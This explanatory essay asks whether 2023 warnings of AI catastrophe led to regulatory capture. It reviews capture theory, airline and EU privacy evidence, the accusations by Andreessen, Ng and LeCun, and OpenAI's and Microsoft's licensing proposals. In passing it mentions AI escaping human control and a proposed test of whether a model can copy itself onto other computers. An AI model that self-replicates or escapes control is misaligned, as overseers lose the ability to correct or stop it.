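# Did Fear of AI Catastrophe Lead to Regulatory Capture? The Predictions of 2023 and What Happened

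## What is regulatory capture, and how could fear of AI lead to it?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence on policymakers leads to policy that serves the industry against the public interest. Starting in the 1950s, political scientists and historians described agencies that served the companies they supervised, and in 1971 the economist George Stigler proposed a theory of regulatory capture. The idea became prominent in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023, when investors, open-source advocates and some researchers predicted that the leading AI companies would use talk of catastrophe to win rules that shut out competitors.

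Regulatory capture requires both that companies influence a policy and that the result harms the public. This definition follows Wei, Ezell and colleagues in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 paper on industry influence over AI policy in the United States. If companies lobby for a policy and it benefits the public, that is not capture, and neither is a harmful law that companies had no hand in. The influence is usually easier to establish than the harm, because people disagree about what AI rules should achieve.

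An industry can gain from too much regulation or from too little. In capture through over-regulation, established firms obtain costly rules, such as licences, that keep out new competitors. This hurts those competitors and the customers they would have served. In capture through under-regulation, firms obtain weak rules, no rules, or the removal of rules, which hurts whoever the missing rules would have protected. Wei and colleagues observe that most commentators on AI mean only over-regulation when they speak of capture. They also question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, since a company that would prefer no rules has a reason to describe any proposed rule as a scheme by its rivals.

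### Stigler's theory and the airlines

Many economists of the 1960s assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries as a rule acquire their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit, though he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. He treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. The state can coerce people in ways no company can, and an industry that can use that power will profit from it. Politicians supply it in exchange for votes and money. The public loses more than the industry gains, but each voter loses little and few will study the matter, whereas a few firms with a lot at stake will organise.

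Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, rules that hinder substitutes or help complementary products, and fixed prices. He thought control over entry was usually worth more than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. He argued that the oil industry sought import quotas, which cost the American public $5 billion or more a year, rather than money from the treasury because existing refiners would have had to divide the money with every new refiner.

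His clearest example of entry control was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that awarded routes and regulated fares for American airlines. *How Airline Markets Work . . . or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) describes how it worked. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, which the industry had wanted, let existing airlines keep their routes under a grandfather clause, a provision that spares existing firms a new requirement. Everyone else had to persuade the Board, and over the next four decades it admitted no new trunk carrier, an airline with a national network. Even a trunk carrier that wanted to fly a route another airline already served had to show that it would not harm the incumbent.

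The Board admitted smaller "local service" airlines from the 1940s but kept them largely to feeder routes, and in 1978 they still carried less than 10 percent of domestic traffic. Between 1938 and 1977, passenger traffic grew by about 14 to 16 percent a year, while mergers reduced the original sixteen trunk carriers to eleven. In 1958 a single airline had an effective monopoly on 23 of the 100 largest city-to-city markets, and two airlines divided another 57 between them. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, estimated that domestic fares were as much as 50 to 100 percent higher than they would have been without the Board.

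Opponents of AI rules often cite this history, as the columnist Erick Erickson does in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). It is good evidence that a permit system can close an industry for decades, but poor evidence about safety rules. The Board's control over routes and fares was separate from the certification of aircraft and the supervision of their operation, which eventually became the Federal Aviation Administration's responsibility. The official reason for restricting entry was to prevent "destructive competition", and Borenstein and Rose report little evidence that economic and safety regulation affected each other. Congress abolished the controls on entry and fares in 1978 but kept safety regulation in place.

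That repeal was a problem for Stigler's theory too. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas were all deregulated within a few years of his article. This was hard to reconcile with a theory in which industries seek and keep barriers to entry, as were the consumer and environmental laws that industry had opposed. Stigler himself had noticed that politics does not always favour the biggest firms. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent.

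In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks. Stigler found that the limits were tighter where railroads ran shorter hauls and so competed more directly with trucks, and he took this as a sign of the railroads' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese report another explanation. States with few people have longer rail hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about the public might have set the same limits. Proof that a rule benefits a large company therefore doesn't prove that the company brought the rule about or that the public is worse off.

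### Baptists and bootleggers

Stigler wrote little about people who campaign for rules out of conviction. Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, added them to the theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In 1976 he had joined a White House council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to save business from expensive mistakes. But he found that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and that some feared he would get rid of them.

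His model was the American law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign publicly for the law because they think Sunday drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, want it because it shuts their legal competitors for one day a week. A politician who votes for the law can give the Baptists' reasons in a speech and accept the bootleggers' support in private. The regulator is content because the rule is easy to administer.

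In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that a durable rule of this sort needs both groups, because moral appeals or campaign contributions alone rarely get a law passed. He also argued that the bootleggers influence the details of the rule. They want a ban on legal Sunday *sales* and would never support a ban on Sunday *drinking*, which Baptists might well prefer, because the bootleggers would lose their customers. Once the sales ban passes, they can rely on the Baptists to watch that the authorities enforce it.

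The two groups need not conspire or even meet, and the Baptists may be right. Yandle's main environmental example was the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers, devices that clean smokestack gases, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law. So did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because it removed the advantage of cleaner western coal. Yandle thought a rule showed signs of this pattern if it set stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, included grandfather clauses, or required one particular technology instead of setting a target and leaving the method open.

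Safety rules are vulnerable to capture for several reasons. Danger makes them seem morally urgent, so anyone who objects can look careless about other people's lives. They also often require tests before sale, which a company with an approved product has already passed. Yandle's example was drug approval, where consumer groups that defend a cautious Food and Drug Administration also help the large manufacturers whose drugs are on the market. And when a technology is complicated, officials depend on the industry to explain it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this reasoning to AI. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere but argues that their warnings give established firms a respectable reason to ask for rules that burden smaller ones.

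People who make the capture argument tend to overlook that a rule can benefit both an industry and the public. A drug-approval process that protects incumbents also keeps dangerous drugs off the market, and the public may be better off overall. Carrigan and Coglianese complain that Stigler gave little attention to such rules. Finding that a rule's supporters profit from it is a reason to read its details closely and ask whether a design that excluded fewer competitors would have protected people equally well.

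### What a fixed cost does to large and small firms

Much of the argument about AI rules depends on fixed costs, which do not grow with the size of the business. Erickson, the columnist, says a large company can easily absorb the cost of compulsory audits but a start-up cannot. The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

Suppose a rule costs every company $5 million a year in audits, paperwork and staff. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, and 50 percent for a company with revenue of $10 million. If both would otherwise keep a fifth of their revenue as profit, the large company's profit falls from $2 billion to $1.995 billion, while the small company goes from a profit of $2 million to a loss of $3 million and closes or sells itself.

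The large firm may now come out ahead. It recovers its $5 million if weaker competition lets it charge 0.05 percent more without losing customers, or if it picks up $25 million in sales from companies that have left, the combined sales of two or three small rivals. This is the bootlegger's calculation, and the large firm gains a moat, a lasting advantage that protects it from competitors.

Now change one clause, so that the rule covers only firms with revenue of $500 million or more.

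| Invented firm | Annual revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $10 billion | $5 million (0.05% of revenue) | $5 million (0.05%) |
| Mid-sized | $500 million | $5 million (1%) | $5 million (1%) |
| Small | $10 million | $5 million (50%) | nothing |

Under the second version, only the large firm pays, so the rule drives out no small rivals and gives the large firm no way to recover its $5 million. A large company that lobbies for this version is asking for a tiny disadvantage. Its support for the first version would be much better evidence of an attempt at capture.

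Even with the exemption, a firm whose revenue grows past $500 million suddenly owes 1 percent of it, twenty times the large firm's share, so a rule of this kind can still favour the leaders over the companies just behind them. Who is exempt also depends on how the rule measures size. A start-up with $10 million in sales and $1 billion from investors is small by revenue, but it may train a very large AI model and fall under a rule that counts computing power. A licence also imposes burdens that the table leaves out, because the applicant has to wait and the authority may refuse.

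### A measured case: European privacy law

One of the better measurements of how large the effect is in practice comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which became enforceable on 25 May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. The law made it riskier for websites to share visitors' data with these vendors.

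They visited each of more than 27,000 popular websites up to 14 times between May and December 2018, using software that recorded which vendors' servers the site contacted. The first visits were in the two days before enforcement began. A week after enforcement began, the average number of vendors per site had fallen by 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.4. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. The index rose by 17 percent, from 146 to 171.

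The rise in concentration came from Google and Facebook. Without them, concentration fell slightly. Among websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competing one and then dropped one of the two, 98.9 percent kept Google's. Both companies still lost customers. Google Analytics, for example, fell from 78 percent of sites to 72 percent. Their market share grew because their competitors lost proportionally more.

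The effect then faded. By the end of 2018 the index for the whole market was back at 146, although advertising, the category regulators had criticised most, was still 6.3 percent more concentrated than before. In their 2022 working paper, *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group of websites unaffected by the law, only one round of visits before the deadline, and no data on prices. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, which may explain why websites returned to their earlier practices. For these reasons, Johnson and colleagues trust the first week's figures more than the later ones. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration increased, which gives some independent support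 for the direction of the result.

The study is useful but indirect evidence about AI. It did not measure compliance costs, so it does not confirm the arithmetic above. Small vendors lost market share because websites, their customers, used fewer vendors and kept the biggest ones. The study also does not document any lobbying for the law by Google or Facebook. A rule can strengthen the leading firms, at least for a while, without regulatory capture.

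### How the pattern could carry over to AI

The argument centres on frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of them sell access to their models over the internet but keep the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) private. Their competitors include the makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

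Some people fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. A government that took this seriously might set up a licensing regime, which forbids training or releasing a model without a public authority's permission. It could use a compute threshold to decide which models need permission. The rule would then apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a computer performs. People who worry about AI would be the Baptists, who support the rule on principle, and the frontier labs would be the bootleggers, who stand to profit from it.

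Whether the rules protect large companies from competition would depend on the details, as Yandle would expect. A high threshold spares small developers, like the exemption in the invented example. A low threshold covers more of them, and a fixed one gradually does too as training runs grow. Open-weight developers cannot recall a model or monitor its use once people have copied it, however much they spend. A licence that required such control would in effect ban open release, even if applying for it were free.

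Governments can also choose light-touch rules, which require companies to disclose information, file reports or publish a safety plan, but not to get permission. Complying costs far less than getting a licence and excludes hardly anyone, so these rules do little to protect established companies from competition. If the danger is real, though, they may be too weak, and companies that steered lawmakers towards them would have achieved capture through under-regulation.

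In the United States, another route to capture is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Its effect on competition and safety depends on what Congress puts in place of the state rules. A federal licence that replaced the rules of all fifty states could protect established companies from new competitors across the whole country at once, while a law that overrode state rules without replacing them would be deregulation.

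## Who predicted capture, and what would count as being right?

At the end of May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that compared the danger from AI with nuclear war and pandemics. The heads of three frontier labs signed it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Critics suspected self-interest almost at once. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which the machine-learning education group fast.ai published on 31 May, observed that the executives who signed were among the people best placed to gain wealth and power from AI, and argued that the rules they had proposed "would further cement their power".

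By the end of October, the investors Marc Andreessen and Bill Gurley and the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun had made the accusation in much stronger terms. Their claims differed, and much of what they said was about the present rather than the future, so their wording matters.

### Andreessen's cartel

Andreessen co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), dated 6 June, borrowed Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers but took its example from Prohibition in the 1920s instead of Sunday closing laws. The Baptists of AI, he wrote, sincerely believe that it could destroy humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" that start-ups and open-source developers could not challenge.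 Like most people in 2023, he called open-weight models "open source".

Andreessen expected the bootleggers to win because he thought they had won before. After the financial crisis of 2008, reformers wanted a law to break up the banks that were "too big to fail". Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act in 2010, but he says the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the banks may have grown for reasons unrelated to the Act, and he doesn't ask how large they would be without it. Carrigan and Coglianese raised the same kind of objection to Stigler's evidence on truck weights.

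Andreessen also stretched Yandle's categories by suggesting that some apparent Baptists are really bootleggers, because universities, think tanks or activist groups pay them to warn about AI. Yandle's bootleggers profit from the rule itself. A think-tank researcher may profit from public concern, but gains nothing when a rule keeps start-ups out of the market. Such researchers may well exaggerate, but that is a different problem from regulatory capture.

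He wrote that the bootleggers use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right, so his argument did not require the warnings to be false. He argued separately that the fear of extinction is a mistake because AI is mathematics and code that people build and control. He wanted governments to let large companies and start-ups build AI as fast as they could, protect neither group, and put no regulatory barriers in the way of open-source AI.

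In July he described the companies' aims more fully on a podcast that his own firm sponsors. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*, quotes him as saying "big companies basically want a government-protected cartel". The barrier would be compliance costs, because an AI company would need large numbers of lawyers, policy staff and former officials. He added that the big companies were lobbying for protection against open-source AI as well as start-ups, and that policymakers in Washington were looking for a way to ban open-source AI. A spokesperson for a16z declined to give examples of the companies he meant, which makes the accusation harder to check.

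The a16z partner Martin Casado presented the firm's case on 6 December 2023 at a Senate forum on AI risk, hosted by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) said that calls for restraint and licensing "will pave the way" for rules that large established companies would exploit at the expense of start-ups. He was more definite about the future than Andreessen had been in most of his essay.

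### Gurley and Ng on open source

Gurley was a general partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, which had invested in Uber. *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023) describes his speech at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles in September 2023, where he had the audience shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" He quoted Stigler and then gave the example of Tropos Networks, a company Benchmark had backed, whose wireless equipment interested hundreds of mayors who hoped to offer free wi-fi downtown. Gurley said that lobbyists for Verizon and Comcast got the Pennsylvania legislature to pass bills protecting the two companies from such challengers, and that similar rules soon spread to other states.

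On AI, Gurley showed a headline about Altman urging senators to regulate the industry. He said the established companies were spreading "a negative open-source message" because they knew open source was their biggest threat. As Mollman reports it, he was accusing the companies of acting from this motive, but he did not predict that any particular law would pass. Gurley closed by saying Silicon Valley had succeeded because it was so far from Washington. The entrepreneur Steve Blank (2023) replied in *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong* that this was poor advice for a start-up entering a regulated market.

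Ng co-founded the research team Google Brain, which later merged with DeepMind, and taught Altman at Stanford. In October 2023 he told The Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore creating fear of human extinction from AI. Business Insider also quotes him calling this fear a weapon for lobbyists who wanted laws that would badly damage the open-source community. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that he called licensing AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation, though he supported "thoughtful regulation".

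Ng's forecast was more modest. He said that the idea of extinction could lead to proposals for licensing, and that licensing would be harmful, but he did not say that any government would adopt it. In December he attended the same Senate forum as Casado, and in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) he called the fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped".

### LeCun's conditional

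LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta. He had shared the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both came to believe that AI might cause human extinction. In October 2023, as the British government prepared for an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, LeCun said in a Financial Times interview, reposted by Today in the Markets, that the companies asking for regulation "want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". He blamed a "superiority complex" among leading companies that believed only they could develop AI safely.

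On 29 October LeCun replied on X to the physicist Max Tegmark, who had told him that snark and corporate lobbying could not refute the arguments for extinction risk. In posts that DailyAI reproduces, LeCun wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture, and that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted a ban on open research. He then made the prediction that people quote most often. "If your fearmongering campaigns succeed", he wrote, a small number of companies would "inevitably" control AI, which he called a catastrophe.

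"Your" refers to Tegmark and the researchers who agreed with him. In Yandle's terms, LeCun was telling the Baptists that they were helping the bootleggers. Two days later, he told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were doing so "inadvertently", so he did not accuse everyone who warned of catastrophe of acting in bad faith.

LeCun worried less about prices and start-ups than Andreessen did. If governments regulated open-source AI out of existence, he wrote, a few companies from the American West Coast and China would control AI platforms and therefore people's "entire digital diet", which would endanger democracy and cultural diversity. On 1 November he wrote that regulating products was fine, and necessary for life-critical uses such as driving assistance, but he objected to regulating research and development, particularly through "arbitrary limits on computation levels".

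### Replies from Hassabis and Hinton

Hassabis responded on 31 October, the day before the summit. In a CNBC interview that appears in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, he denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He was worried about near-term harms such as misinformation and bias, about people misusing AI, and, in the longer term, about whether humans could control systems more capable than themselves. He wanted to discuss regulation early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

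His denial is weak evidence about motive, since a sincere executive and a cynical one would both have made it. Hassabis also did not answer LeCun's argument about consequences. When he spoke of misuse, he mentioned the spread of AI systems and who has access to them, a concern that leads some people to favour limits on open-weight models. A reader could accept everything he said about the dangers and still agree with LeCun that such limits would leave AI in a few hands.

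Hinton had a better reply on motive. He wrote that Ng was treating the idea of extinction as a big-tech conspiracy, and that "a datapoint that does not fit" was that Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the threat. This is good evidence that at least one famous person who gave the warning wasn't doing so for his employer. But Ng had accused certain large companies of spreading fear to escape competition, and they could do that even if independent researchers sincerely held the same fear.

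### What the accusers stood to gain

All four accusers had interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and he ended his essay by promising to keep backing them. In 2023 he also sat on the board of Meta, which was giving away its Llama models. In his notes on the essay, the critic Alan Jacobs complains that Andreessen attacks the motives of people "paid to attack AI" without examining his own, although he gets richer as AI succeeds. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, the host told him that investors tend to "talk their book", or promote what they own. Andreessen joked that the programme's other guests were no purer.

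Mollman points out that venture capitalists such as Gurley may benefit if start-ups find it easier to challenge the leading companies. Ng leads AI Fund, which builds start-ups and published his Senate statement on its website.

The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggests that LeCun's employer, Meta, may have wanted Llama to become a standard platform for AI applications, as Google's Android is for smartphones, and to earn money from services around it. Rules that stopped companies from publishing their models would have ended that plan. The Decoder nevertheless thinks that LeCun believed what he said, because he was respected enough to choose his employer and may have started Meta's open-source strategy himself.

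Later events give that reading some support. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) reported in November 2025 that LeCun was leaving Meta, the latest star researcher to leave a large technology company. In January 2026 the CFA Institute (2026), an association of investment professionals, quoted him as telling a British parliamentary group on AI that the biggest risk he saw was a "capture of information by a small number of companies through proprietary systems". So he kept the view after his employer changed, although as a competitor of OpenAI and Google he still had reason to dislike their dominance.

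The accusers' financial interests don't settle whether they were right. Those interests are a good reason to discount what they merely assert, especially claims that outsiders cannot check, such as what a rival executive privately believes. But they don't change a lobbying record, the text of a law or the number of open models on the market. If a financial interest were enough to dismiss the accusation, it would also be enough to dismiss the labs' warnings about catastrophe. Andreessen himself wrote that it isn't sufficient to identify the actors and impugn their motives.

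All four accusers stood to gain if governments left start-ups and open models alone, so they were more likely to overstate the danger of capture through over-regulation than to notice capture through under-regulation. None of them mentioned the second kind in these statements. Gurley did propose immediate public disclosure of the money people give to politicians, which would help to expose both kinds.

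### Five claims that can fail separately

The accusers treated several claims as one, though the claims need different evidence and some could be true while others are false. For example, the labs might ask for licences and not get them, or a few firms might come to dominate AI without any help from the law.

| Claim | Who made it in 2023 | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
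| **Request:** labs would ask for licences | Ng spoke of licences; Andreessen, Gurley and LeCun spoke of lobbying or regulation in general | A lab proposes a compulsory permit, especially one that covers much smaller rivals | Labs ask only for light-touch rules, or oppose permits when legislators propose them |
| **Licence:** governments would enact them | Casado forecast rules that incumbents would exploit; Andreessen said that bootleggers win; Ng feared licensing proposals | A law in force forbids training or releasing a model without permission | Governments enact only light-touch rules, or none |
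| **Open-model:** rules would suppress open models | Andreessen, Ng and LeCun, with Gurley describing a campaign against open source | A law bans open release or sets conditions that open developers cannot meet | Open-weight models remain legal, capable and widely used |
| **Concentration:** a few firms would control AI as a result | Andreessen, Casado and LeCun | Rivals leave and the leaders' share rises after a rule takes effect, mainly where it applies | Many firms still compete, or the market concentrates equally where no such rule exists |
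| **Motive:** the warnings were a pretext | Andreessen (of chief executives), Gurley, Ng and LeCun | Internal records show that executives did not believe their warnings, or the warnings change with commercial advantage | Labs accept rules that cost them more than their rivals, or warned before they had anything to gain |

The request claim depends more on the details of the proposal than on the word "regulation". Gurley treated Altman's call for regulation as a sign of capture, but a company that calls for regulation may mean a duty to publish a safety plan. Even a request for licences is ambiguous if it exempts small developers, as in the example of the invented firms.

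To count as right, the licence claim needs a law in force. A bill that fails in committee shows only that someone wanted licences, and a voluntary test before release does not forbid anything. Official pressure to hold back a model should also count, even if nobody calls it a licence, as long as the company would face a penalty for releasing the model anyway.

A company may stop releasing open-weight models because it would rather sell access to them, which would not show that regulators had suppressed them. Developers might also hold back because they fear lawsuits under a vague law, even if no clause bans open release. Telling these cases apart requires looking at when a developer changed course, what reasons it gave, and whether developers outside the law's reach did the same.

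The concentration claim depends on the words "as a result", meaning that regulation must have caused the concentration. Axios pointed out in 2025 that competing at the frontier takes enormous computing power, access to data and a tolerance for long losses, all of which favour companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta. The market could therefore become concentrated without any AI law. LeCun's remark of January 2026 was about proprietary systems and did not mention licences. To attribute concentration to regulation, one would want something like the measurement Johnson and colleagues made of European privacy law, but with the comparison group they lacked.

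Motive is the hardest to test because people usually have more than one. In a March 2023 interview that Mollman quotes, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, explained why the company no longer published its models. He said it would be unwise to open-source very powerful AI, but that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Because this was awkward for him to admit, it is valuable evidence that commercial motives influenced OpenAI's own secrecy. It does not show that Sutskever's fears were false or that OpenAI wanted a law to impose the same secrecy on others.

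Regulatory capture can happen without a pretext. Executives who sincerely fear catastrophe could still obtain a rule that protects their companies and harms the public, and cynical executives could try for such a rule and fail. The motive claim is therefore about blame, and a person can reject it while accepting the other four.

### Forecasts and warnings

Each accuser's claim determines whether it would be refuted if several years passed and no government required a licence. LeCun warned that if the campaigns succeeded, a few companies would end up in control. His warning would be false only if the campaigns succeeded and a few companies did not end up in control, so the absence of licences would leave it untested.

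Casado forecast that calls for licensing will lead to rules that the established companies exploit, so he was wrong if no such rules arrive. Andreessen comes close to a forecast when he writes that the bootleggers win and that this is happening "right now". But he also writes that they "often" get what they want, so a single case in which they fail would make his theory less likely but wouldn't refute it.

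Suppose, using invented numbers, that a licensing law within three years has a 60 percent chance if Andreessen's theory is right and a 10 percent chance if it is wrong. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely should, after three years without a law, give the theory a probability of 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31 percent. That is a real drop from 50 percent, but well short of a refutation.

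We also can't tell from the absence of licences whether the companies tried to get them. Gurley's remarks, and LeCun's charge against the three executives, described what the labs were already doing, so they could be true even if the attempt at regulatory capture failed.

Warnings can also help to prevent what they describe. Andreessen told Stratechery that he wrote his essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels and he could not let it continue. LeCun spoke out days before an international summit, and Ng and Casado went to the Senate. If arguments like theirs helped to stop licensing, they got the outcome they wanted. But crediting the warnings requires evidence that a licensing law had a realistic chance of passing and that the opposition changed the result, because otherwise anyone could warn of something and take credit when it didn't happen.

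LeCun's warning is untested, but the history of the Civil Aeronautics Board and the study of European privacy law both make it more plausible. Neither comes close to justifying the word "inevitably", because a single country with both a licensing regime and a competitive AI market would disprove it.

LeCun also didn't say clearly what it would mean for the campaigns to "succeed". If light-touch rules count as success, his condition is easy to meet, and a few companies should end up controlling AI wherever legislators enact such rules. If success means the end of open-source AI, the condition is much harder to meet, and his conclusion is true almost by definition, because only proprietary systems would remain. The second reading fits his other posts better.

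None of the four forecasts gave a date, so someone who still expects licences can always say that the prediction was early. That may be true, since laws often follow years of proposals, but it is a new forecast and should come with a deadline or with signs that would show it coming true, such as a licensing bill gaining votes.

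## Did the labs call for licences in 2023 to shut out rivals?

OpenAI and Microsoft both called for licences in May 2023, shortly before Andreessen published his essay. The accusers were right that at least these two companies had made the request, but they were describing a past event rather than predicting one. How far the request shows a motive to shut out rivals depends on whom the licences would have covered and what other reasons the companies had for wanting them.

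### What OpenAI asked for

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*, a rush transcript). Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety standards, including a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether AI tools should need a licence, as nuclear power plants do, Altman replied, "We've been calling for this."

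Altman wanted licences for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 would not need one. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line, Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though the number would have to change as algorithms improved. He would have preferred to base the line on dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He proposed a different framework for start-ups, researchers and open-source developers with less capable models.

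Altman also described capture through over-regulation, without using the term. He told Senator Peter Welch that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. He said one danger was a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't".

In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked more loosely for "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. Registration requires no permission, so a light-touch rule could have satisfied this request.

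Six days after the hearing, Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). For the most powerful future systems, they wanted an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect developers, demand audits and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source projects could develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without a licence or audit. Altman repeated this exemption on Twitter "to make this harder to willfully misinterpret" (post reproduced by CriptoTendencias).

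The three men also suggested that developers might agree to limit how much frontier AI capability grows each year. Such an agreement would have slowed the market leaders and left smaller developers free to catch up, although agreements among leaders to hold back their products normally raise antitrust concerns.

### Microsoft's version, and the researchers'

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and ran its models, made a more detailed request on 25 May. In *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023), its president, Brad Smith, endorsed Altman's call and asked for a new regulator to license the training and deployment of "highly capable" models. Developers would have to notify the regulator before large training runs, assess the risks and let outside experts test the model before release. The datacentres that hosted these models would also need licences, and would have to meet cybersecurity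 and physical security standards to get them.

Christina Montgomery of IBM told the senators that she did not think a new agency was necessary, although she said some AI tools might need a licence. IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI, such as elections. Smith also quotes a white paper from the same month in which Google advised governments to have existing regulators update their rules for AI. So the claim that the labs asked for licences is true of OpenAI and Microsoft but not of the whole industry.

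In July, 24 researchers and lawyers published a more cautious proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). They recommended a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcing the standards. One option for enforcement was to require licences to deploy frontier models, and perhaps to develop them. Another was an authority that could identify and punish violations. The group warned against both over-regulation and moving too slowly.

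Seven of the 24 authors, including three of the six lead authors, listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation. The rest came mostly from universities and think tanks, and the paper carried a note that authorship did not imply agreement with every claim. Lab employees therefore helped to develop the idea of licensing, but the paper was not a lobbying demand by their employers.

### Who would have needed a licence?

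In the example of the invented firms, a rule that spared small companies gave the large one no way to recover its costs. If OpenAI and Microsoft meant what they said about exemptions, licensing was a poor way to get rid of start-ups. But nobody could tell how many rivals the rule would have covered, because neither company gave a figure for the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their own definition of a frontier model was too imprecise to use in a law.

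The companies also offered to help design the licensing system. Smith promised that Microsoft would share its specialised knowledge to help governments define the threshold and requirements for a licence. Altman told Kennedy that he would send a list of safety tests and recommend people who could run the agency. Officials would have needed such help, because few people outside the labs understood the newest models. But Yandle's bootleggers also try to shape the details of regulation, and a company that helps write the test for a licence is well placed to pass it.

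Developers of open-weight models had the most to lose. Smith wanted the regulator to license powerful models for permitted uses in a licensed datacentre, with monitoring after release. A developer cannot meet those conditions for a model that anyone can download. Altman's assurance to open-source developers likewise covered only models below the threshold. Under Microsoft's version, Meta would have had to stop publishing Llama models once they reached the threshold.

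This supports Ng's and Gurley's suspicion that big companies wanted protection from open source, but it also fits a sincere fear of misuse. Anderljung and colleagues gave the rapid spread of models as one of three reasons frontier AI needed special rules, since people who copy a model can remove its safeguards. Someone who believed a future model could help amateurs make a biological weapon would want to stop its free release even if no company gained from the ban.

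### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Hawley was sceptical at first. At the May hearing he said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and he proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a critic of current AI, replied that lawsuits could take a decade and that existing law had gaps.

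By September Hawley had come to support both. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) describes the outline that he and Blumenthal announced on 8 September. An independent body would license AI developers, and companies would be legally accountable for the harm their systems caused. The framework also covered national security, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children. Microsoft said in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* that the framework embraced many of the company's own principles.

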